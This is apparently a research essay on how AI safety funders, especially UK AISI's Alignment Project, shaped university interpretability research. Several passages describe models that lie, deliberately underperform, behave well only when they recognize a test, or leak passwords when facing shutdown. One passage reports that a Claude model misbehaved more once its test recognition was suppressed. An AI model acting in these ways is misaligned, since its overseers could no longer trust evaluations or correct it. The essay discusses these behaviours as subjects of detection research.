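UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute joined later.

The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, almost half of the £12 million increase and about a fifth of the new total. Coefficient Giving is not on the published list of backers.

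Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By that estimate, the project's original £15 million was a large addition. Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical AI safety that year is $46 million, but it covers a wider range of research. Transformer also noted that ARIA, a UK government research agency, had already committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme.

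UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is under 7.5% of the applications and 59% of the shortlist. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

If the 60 projects received the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000. UK AISI's statements differ on whether all of it was awarded. In February it described £27 million as the funding available, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described over £27 million as already awarded. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

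### What the agenda asks of interpretability

UK AISI wanted projects that prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, or that produce systems that don't try. Its research agenda covers many fields, including interpretability, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. UK AISI said it described some fields in more detail mainly because its teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that it would also consider questions outside the agenda.

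UK AISI's *Interpretability* divides the field into four problems. The first is lie detection, which Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences had also asked researchers to study. UK AISI wanted to know whether there are internal mechanisms that every deceptive model must use. If there are, a detector for them could work on future models as well as present ones.

It also asked what a lie detector measures. When a user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital, a probe that finds "Sydney" in the activations may have detected the model's representation of the user's belief rather than the model's own belief. Researchers could test the probe on conversations in which the user's belief, the model's answer and the truth all differ. UK AISI suggested combining such probes with direct questions, which would focus the model on one claim. The probe might still work even if the model lies convincingly.

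The second problem is whether current methods will work on later models. UK AISI was interested in reducing the compute needed to train SAEs, and in a known fault of SAEs caused by the penalty on active features. Suppose one feature represents words starting with M and another represents "Monday". When the model processes "Monday", both should be active, which gives a total of 2λ under the penalty described earlier. Training can reduce this to λ by adding the "starts with M" information to the "Monday" feature and keeping the general feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general feature no longer activates on "Monday", so a monitor that relied on it would miss that word.

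A feature for deception with a similar gap could miss the case that matters, which gives a safety reason to study this technical fault. UK AISI didn't require the comparisons with black-box methods that Open Philanthropy had demanded. It invited tests on superhuman chess programs and biological models, whose features may have no name in human language, and on models that reason in their activations instead of in words.

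Third, UK AISI wanted reliable ways to intervene on a model's internals. Such interventions could draw out the full ability of a model that underperforms on purpose. They could also change a model's beliefs about its situation when prompting can't, so that researchers could see how it behaves. Researchers might also search for a wording of a test question that keeps its meaning but doesn't activate the features for "this is a test".

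The last problem is to find "bad contexts", situations where a model would behave maliciously. A model might pass every test its developer has thought of but leak passwords if it read that the company was about to shut it down. Researchers would use the model's internals to find such a text before an attacker finds it or the model encounters it by accident. Developers could then include similar situations in training.

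This agenda is broader than Schmidt Sciences' call on deception, since it allows for research on SAE training. However, every problem on it is linked to the safety of future systems, so researchers who wanted to study how models represent grammar would have to show how their work relates to safety.

### An award for research on test awareness

One award that clearly involves model internals went to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will lead a study of whether models can detect when they are being tested. The institute reports that the grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. All three leaders also have positions at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center.

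Test awareness matters because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only during them. In a simple experiment, a researcher might average the model's activations on test prompts and on ordinary requests, take the difference between the two averages as a direction d, and steer the model away from d while it answers a test. If the model then helps with more harmful requests, its good behaviour may have depended on recognizing the test. But test prompts are often tidier than real ones, so d might represent neat writing. The researcher would need to repeat the experiment with test prompts rewritten in an ordinary style. Steering with a random direction of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

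The team plans to publish benchmarks, probes, steering code, and recipes for deliberately training models to have the problem. These would be useful to other university groups. Access to internal mechanisms is only one of six research areas that the ELLIS Institute lists for the project, so counting the full grant would overstate spending on interpretability.

UK AISI highlighted three other awards, none for a conventional interpretability project. The nonprofit LawZero is building a system whose parts communicate in natural language, which should make its reasoning easier to inspect. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying incentives for AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Open Philanthropy also listed Ganguli as a recipient of interpretability funding.

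### Terms, cloud credits and influence

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked for about three weeks with a research sponsor from UK AISI, who commented on their methods, risks and budget, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A separate panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the panel, so they did not judge proposals they had helped to write.

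This arrangement gives a funder influence that NSF's partners did not have. The funder can suggest a different experiment before anyone has scored the proposal, and the applicant has a strong reason to agree. The advice may well improve the research, since UK AISI employs specialists in these subjects, but it makes the finished proposal weaker evidence of what the university group originally wanted to do.

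The private backers' influence is harder to judge. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect the choice of projects, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* from the news digest Particle.news. But UK AISI had told applicants that certain funders might apply additional scoring methods and that publication rules would depend on the source of the money. Conditions may therefore vary within the pool, depending on which funder supports a project. The ELLIS Institute's money, for example, comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

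Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, is one of the project's expert advisers. UK AISI says the advisers guide the programme's direction and research focus, which is different from voting on awards. It also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review.

UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, so a university has to cover salaries first. The university owns the resulting intellectual property but must give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it. The grant covers salaries and a share of overheads, but not equipment that will mainly be useful after the project ends, so a group could not use it to buy a long-lasting GPU cluster.

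At the launch, UK AISI offered up to £5 million in dedicated cloud credits, DIGIT reported. Applicants could request computing from AWS and other providers, or dedicated hardware if they needed it for security. UK AISI also offers API credits.

At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, £5 million is about $6.7 million. An equal split among 60 projects would give each about $112,000, enough for about 37,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour. That is about 30 times what the basic set of 32 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B would need, so a group could afford to compare several SAE designs across a whole model. The economists probably needed far less than an equal share, which would leave more for the other projects.

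### The second round

In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also gave summer as the expected time for applications to reopen. By August, UK AISI had changed its notice to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

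UK AISI gave no reason in that notice. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist at the launch, now leads Resolution, the research organization that Coefficient Giving funds. His move may have affected UK AISI's plans, but there is no evidence that it did. Whatever the reason, a university postdoc on a two-year award cannot count on a second grant from the same programme, and anyone who planned to apply in the summer has to find another funder.

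### Public money without a safety partner

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research in any field, on topics that researchers propose themselves, and selects projects only on scientific excellence. Its Starting Grants normally provide early-career researchers with up to €1.5 million over five years. An interpretability researcher can apply with a purely scientific question and has enough time to supervise a doctoral student to completion. The Alignment Project can pay more per year, but it recommended projects of six to 24 months and did not intend to fund a full doctorate.

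NSF's award for NDIF also had no safety partner and paid for a facility that researchers can use for any topic. NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy was much more closely tied to safety, but its first awards did less for interpretability. A funder's interest in safety evidently doesn't lead to research on model internals unless the programme's rules allow for it.

The White House gave another reason to support the field in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, arguing that poor understanding of how advanced models work makes them hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan did not set a budget for the programme. A recommendation does not itself provide funding; an agency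 must first set aside money and invite proposals, as NSF did for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

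## How far the funders' goals changed what universities studied

The main programmes differ in what they offered and in whether they required a safety purpose, as the table shows.

| Programme | Stated goal | Sum | Duration | What recipients got | Safety purpose required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: NDIF | Let academics study the internals of large models | $9 million | 4 years | Hosted models, software, training | No |
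| US agencies: NAIRR pilot | Widen access to AI research resources | Varies by project | 1 year | Computing time and credits | No |
| Open Philanthropy: 2021 call | Reduce risks from advanced AI | $16.6 million, all topics | Up to 2 years | Project money | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy: three later grants to Bau's laboratory | Reduce risks from advanced AI | $1.77 million | 2 years for each research grant | Research money, a postdoctoral post | Not in the published purposes |
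| Open Philanthropy: 2025 call | Reduce risks from advanced AI | $40 million planned, all topics | 6 months to 2 years for university projects | Project money, start-up packages, computing | Yes |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Support safety claims with rigorous evidence | $20 million planned | Up to 3 or 4 years | Project money | Yes |
| OpenAI: Superalignment grants | Keep superhuman AI safe | $10 million | 1–2 years | Project money, fellowships | Yes |
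| Schmidt Sciences: 2026 interpretability pilot | Detect and prevent deception by models | $300,000 to $1 million a project | 1–3 years | Money, computing | Yes, deception only |
| UK AISI and partners: Alignment Project | Prevent dangerous actions by AI systems | £27 million | 6–24 months recommended | Money, cloud credits, advice | Yes |
| CAIS: GPU cluster | Reduce existential risks from AI | $2.8 million in 2023 | By project | GPU time, user support | Yes |
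| OpenAI and Anthropic: API credits | Support outside research | Usually $1,000 or less | 12 months at OpenAI | Queries to closed models | Only at Anthropic |
| Google: Gemma 3 credits | Promote academic breakthroughs | $10,000 an award | One-off award | Cloud credits | No |
| Manifund: TransformerLens and SAELens | Back promising projects, many in AI safety | About $25,000 | A few months | Maintainers' pay | No fixed rule |

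The sums are not directly comparable because several cover programmes in which interpretability was one topic among many. The last column also doesn't show how widely the safety conditions differ, since one can require a new experiment or just an extra paragraph in the proposal.

### Four ways a goal can reach a laboratory

A funder can pursue its goal by choosing people. Open Philanthropy did this with its later grants to Bau, and Good Ventures with its gift for Potts's group at Stanford. FAR.AI relied on nominations, and Manifund's regrantors backed programmers they knew. OpenAI's award to Oxford paid for a doctoral student's own agenda. Such funding lets people do more of what they already do. Even if no researcher switches topic, it can change the field, because the chosen laboratories grow and train more students.

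Conditions on projects affect research more directly. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call required applicants to run black-box comparisons that some would have skipped, and Schmidt Sciences accepted only work on deception. NSF's joint programme required a testable safety property for a whole system. UK AISI's sponsors could suggest changes to an experiment before reviewers saw the proposal. Open Philanthropy's grant to Harvard named a specific question, though it was close to the group's existing interests. CAIS and Anthropic restrict the topic but not the method, and CAIS's restriction was broad enough to include basic research on how models represent a task.

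Applicants can also meet a safety condition by redescribing work they would have done anyway. The 2021 call made this possible because it asked applicants to argue that their research would reduce risk but let them choose the subject. Some projects in the Alignment Project, OpenAI's programme or on the CAIS cluster may also have begun this way.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether researchers changed their plans to suit a funder or only redescribed existing work. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy starred "alternatives to adversarial training", in which researchers search for activations that trigger bad behaviour and train the model to resist them. The search has to stay close to activations that real text could produce, and Open Philanthropy suggested using the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to set that boundary. An SAE researcher could therefore move into a favoured area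 with familiar tools, but would have to run a robustness experiment that the original project did not need.

Finally, a funder can pay for tools that serve any purpose. NDIF and NAIRR do so by design. Google's credits and OpenAI's API credits are nearly as flexible, although each ties the user to the company's own models. Manifund's regrantors paid for TransformerLens and SAELens partly to support safety research, but a linguist can download the same code. In these cases, the funder's goal affects which tools exist but has little influence on how people use them.

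### Two communities and one label

Much of the argument about influence concerns a split between two groups of researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces one group to natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference series added an interpretability track in 2020.

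The other group grew out of computer vision and AI safety. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. His circle turned to language models in 2021. Many newcomers joined because they believed these models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023, they published mostly on blogs and forums.

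When the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. But many NLP researchers then adopted the newcomers' label. Saphra and Wiegreffe give money as one reason. They write that "Funders need grant recipients" and that charities linked to effective altruism had distributed millions in research grants.

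Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish technical uses of the label "mechanistic" from cultural ones. The narrowest technical use describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, while the broadest cultural use covers all interpretability research. A laboratory may adopt the label in the broad sense without changing its experiments. Such redescription across the field means that a count of papers with "mechanistic" in the title would overstate how much the research changed.

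*Mechanistic?* is a history based on papers, workshops and public posts, and doesn't measure how many people changed their work because of funding. Accounts also differ on how widely the label spread. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash but finds that academics had not broadly adopted the label.

Safety funders later supported critics of the movement they had helped to create, at least after those critics began working on questions the funders cared about. Belinkov appears on the latest list of recipients under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and Wiegreffe received a grant from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

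### Built, narrowed or bypassed

Supporters of safety funding can argue that it built the field when others would not. Open Philanthropy was paying for Bau's research two years before NSF funded NDIF. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are hardly partisan, credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity. Some researchers say they depended on such money. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) thanks the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, for funding the project and "making it possible at all".

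Acknowledgements tend to be generous out of politeness, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without the funding. A stronger reason to doubt that safety funding created the field is that BlackboxNLP was already a popular academic workshop on interpreting language models four years before Open Philanthropy's first grants under the 2021 call. Safety funding more plausibly enlarged the field and paid for some of its shared tools.

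The opposite criticism is that the money narrowed research to a few questions and methods. There is good evidence that it narrowed the questions. Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI had separate review processes, but all four asked researchers for ways to detect lies or deception. Groups with a different question about model internals had fewer places to apply.

Grants do not appear to have driven the choice of methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the mechanistic community, and they list eleven follow-ups to the company's 2023 results on SAEs. Anthropic's research started this rush of work, and Open Philanthropy tried to slow it in 2025 by discouraging small improvements to SAEs.

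Some researchers with safety funding also kept their older interests. Linguistics is still a niche but growing topic in mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Potts, whose Stanford group received the Good Ventures gift, co-wrote a 2024 benchmark that tests causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. He may have paid for it from another source, but the gift didn't require him to give up linguistics.

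Free models and tools may have mattered more than public or philanthropic grants. A student with no grant can download Llama and a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma, and look up a feature on Neuronpedia. Studies that compare many papers' funding statements with their content or citations help test this idea.

The most relevant study is *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), which covers 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 AI models. Language models sorted each paper by whether it only mentioned a model, used it unchanged or extended it, for example by fine-tuning, and extracted the funders from the acknowledgements. The analysis compared papers from the same year and field, adjusting for paper length and industry co-authors.

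Public funding was associated with more use of open-weight models, and private funding with more extension of models. Industry cloud credits were associated with less use of open-weight models, and donated hardware and supercomputer time with more. That pattern fits the cases above, since researchers can run white-box experiments with GPU time but not with API credits. It may also reflect who applies, because a scientist who already plans to use a closed model has more reason to ask for API credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan don't claim that funding caused these differences.

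Among papers with no identified funder, 82.6% engaged most closely with a model whose weights can be downloaded. Researchers apparently turn to open-weight models even when no grant requires it. However, many papers have no funding statement, so this group includes some that were funded.

Companies also influence academic research through co-authorship. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) examined 100 papers from a leading NLP conference in 2022 and found that 44% had at least one author with an industry affiliation, compared with 24% in an earlier study covering 2019–2021. Company co-authors bring methods and computers that do not appear in grant records.

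In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found less direct company funding among about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit funders. These are minimum figures, because the database takes funders mainly from acknowledgements.

Neither funding study separates safety funders from other funders. Trišović and Sivaloganathan count Open Philanthropy as private, in the same category as Google and Nvidia. Gnewuch and colleagues group nonprofit funders with public ones, so Open Philanthropy would share a category with NSF. A researcher could reclassify the funders by name, then check whether papers funded by safety funders differ in topic or method from those funded by NSF. This comparison would not show whether the funders changed the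 research or chose people who already worked that way.

### What grant records leave out

Grant records show what a group did with the money. To measure a funder's influence, one also needs to know what the same group would have done without it. Let Y be the share of a group's papers that deal with deception over the three years after it applies. The effect of a grant on that group is

effect = Y(with the grant) − Y(without the grant).

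No one can observe both what a group studied with a grant and what it would have studied without one. Wattenberg and Viégas, for example, were already studying questions close to the one named in their Harvard grant. If all their later papers were on that topic, the grant could still account for none, some or all of that research.

A comparison between funded and unfunded groups is tempting, but it would mislead, because funders choose strong applicants who share their interests. A fairer test uses applicants near the dividing line:

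1. Get the reviewers' scores for every proposal, including the rejected ones.
2. Keep the groups that only just won and those that only just lost. They should be similar in quality and interests.
3. Collect all the papers each group publishes in the next three years, whoever paid for them.
4. Have readers who don't know which groups won classify the papers by topic and method.
5. Compare the averages. A difference between the two sets of groups estimates what the award changed.

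The Alignment Project could be used to compare groups that won funding with groups that narrowly missed it. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 that came close. If half the groups on each side later published on deception, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way. Comparing only the 15 groups nearest the funding cutoff on each side would raise it to about 36 points. One round could reveal a large effect but would miss a moderate one, and interpretability groups make up only part of the list. Funders would probably have to pool records from several programmes to detect a moderate effect.

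Rejected applicants also find money elsewhere. Huan Sun and Shi Feng each received support from both Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy or its successor. If a group that narrowly loses one safety grant wins another, comparing it with groups that narrowly won the first grant measures the effect of a single award and understates the effect of safety funding as a whole.

The test also misses changes made before the application deadline. A professor who drops a project on grammar to write a proposal on lie detection has already changed course, whether or not the proposal is funded. To detect such changes, one could compare applicants' papers before and after a call with those of similar researchers who had long grants and no reason to apply. If the same group sent one project to the ERC as basic science and to UK AISI as safety research, comparing the two proposals would also show how much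 of the planned work differed and how much had only been reworded.

Funders hold most of the evidence on how far their goals changed what universities studied. NSF let Open Philanthropy see proposals and anonymised reviews from their joint programme, so controlled access is possible. FAR.AI's nominations would be less useful, because researchers who weren't nominated have no score.

### Why researchers turned to practical tasks

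Interpretability research has moved from general explanations of networks towards practical tasks such as catching harmful requests. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 pilot pushed in this direction, but the methods' own results might have caused the change. The clearest evidence for that comes from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team doesn't depend on these grants.

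The team had invested heavily in SAEs, and scaling them to larger models was one of its two main goals in an earlier progress update. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether SAEs helped with a task people already wanted done: detecting prompts in which a user intends harm, including prompts that use tricks absent from the training data.

The researchers read the activations of Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter chat model at layer 20. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The hard test used another 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making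 harmless prompts look harmful.

The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, with a sparse SAE probe, which works the same way but uses only a few of the SAE's features.

The researchers expected the sparse probe to do better on the hard test. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should detect "harm" without relying on incidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation.

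They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and on similar new prompts, and 0.999 on the hard test. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on the hard test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

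Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered performance by only about 0.001 on the training data, but on the hard test it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones a safety monitor most needs to handle.

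The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, as the team admits. The researchers had learned from SAE features that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected such flaws before training any probe. Without those corrections, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. Smith and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which SAEs were slightly better at detecting biological misuse.

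The team gave SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in the method. It didn't treat one negative result on one task as enough reason to change direction, and also cited disappointing results from other groups on steering and on removing knowledge from models.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their peer-reviewed paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. Their work is not fully independent confirmation, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects and the two lead authors did the research in Nanda's group at the MATS fellowship programme.

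By December 2025 the DeepMind team had developed a research programme from its experience. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move away from complete reverse-engineering towards work that researchers can test on today's models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a "proxy task", a measurable problem that tracks a larger safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

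Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

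The episode counts against the idea that grant conditions caused the turn to strong baselines. A company team outside the grant system made the same change and gave its own experiments as the reason. Open Philanthropy's February 2025 guide had also drawn on earlier comparisons in which white-box methods did poorly. The funder and the company were probably reacting to the same kind of evidence, which universities would have seen without a call for proposals. The call may still have spread the practice by making it a condition of funding.

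Safety goals are still part of the explanation. The DeepMind team built its programme around making artificial general intelligence go well, and it urges academics who share that aim to follow the programme. Its advice to choose a safety task is less useful to a linguist who wants to know how models represent tense, though the team thinks everyone should test their explanations against objective results. The shared goal seems to have spread through colleagues and published results at least as much as through grant conditions.

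### One large donor and one large grant

Dependence on a few safety funders has grown along with their budgets. Rough public estimates of AI safety giving in 2025 include $400 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, about $10 million each from Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, and $6 million from Manifund. On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the total, although some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another.

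Funding is forecast to be larger in 2026 and less concentrated in one donor. Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion. Longview might direct $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, might start with $250 million. If all the published estimates proved right, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to a little over half. A professor rejected by one donor would then have more places to apply, provided the donors did not all want the same kind of research.

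The share of this funding that reaches university interpretability groups is unknown. The totals include policy work, training programmes and nonprofits, and the largest recent award, $160 million from Coefficient Giving, went to Resolution, the nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Of that grant, $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The full grant slightly exceeds the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team spread over more than 200 grants in 2025. The firm portion alone is twelve times NSF's award for NDIF.

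Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate much of the research with AI. Some of its topics, including how and what networks learn, are close to interpretability, but it is not an interpretability institute, and its grant does not belong in totals for spending on circuits or SAEs.

The grant matters to universities mainly because of who Resolution is recruiting and how quickly the funding was approved. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics before joining the nonprofit Timaeus, and members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. It offers pay well above academic levels, though less than AI companies can offer when shares are included. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, about half the time it expected a professor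 to wait under the 2025 call.

Resolution's founders argue that a single organization lets specialists in different theories work together daily, and that companies may share their strongest models only with groups that can afford good security. They expect powerful AI within a few years, and on that view funding a four-year doctorate is slow to produce results. This argument is weaker for anyone who expects powerful AI to take longer. The founders acknowledge that they don't plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and that hiring experienced people may leave fewer to mentor others elsewhere.

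Independent organizations were already prominent in the field. The agenda paper by Sharkey and colleagues lists at least six authors from the nonprofit Apollo Research, along with others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. FAR.AI once distributed $12 million to outside researchers, but it has announced plans to spend its newer funding mainly on its own staff and programmes. UK AISI funded many academics in its first round but doesn't expect to repeat that round in 2026.

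These cases make it likely that independent organizations are taking a larger share of safety money, but universities could still be receiving more than before. For example, if universities had received 40% of Open Philanthropy's $46 million for technical safety in 2024 and 20% of its $157 million in 2025, their share would have halved while their income rose from $18 million to $31 million. Funders still fund universities, including through grants to Wiegreffe, Feng and the Alignment Project's academic winners. Settling the question would require sorting several years of Coefficient Giving's public grants by type of recipient and using their descriptions to identify those for interpretability.

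Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that "some generous resources could disappear" if safety researchers lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. The DeepMind team's change of direction shows how quickly opinion can change. Groups whose salaries come from a safety funder are more exposed to such a shift than groups with an NSF or ERC grant, because the terms of those grants don't depend on whether the method still looks useful for safety.

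Some of the Resolution money may return to the wider field, because the committed part includes a small budget for regranting to outside alignment research and to shared infrastructure that Resolution relies on. Even 1% of the $108 million would be more than 40 times what Manifund's regrantors gave TransformerLens and SAELens in 2025. Regranting would also make Resolution another organization that decides which academic tools get maintained, based on its view of what helps alignment.
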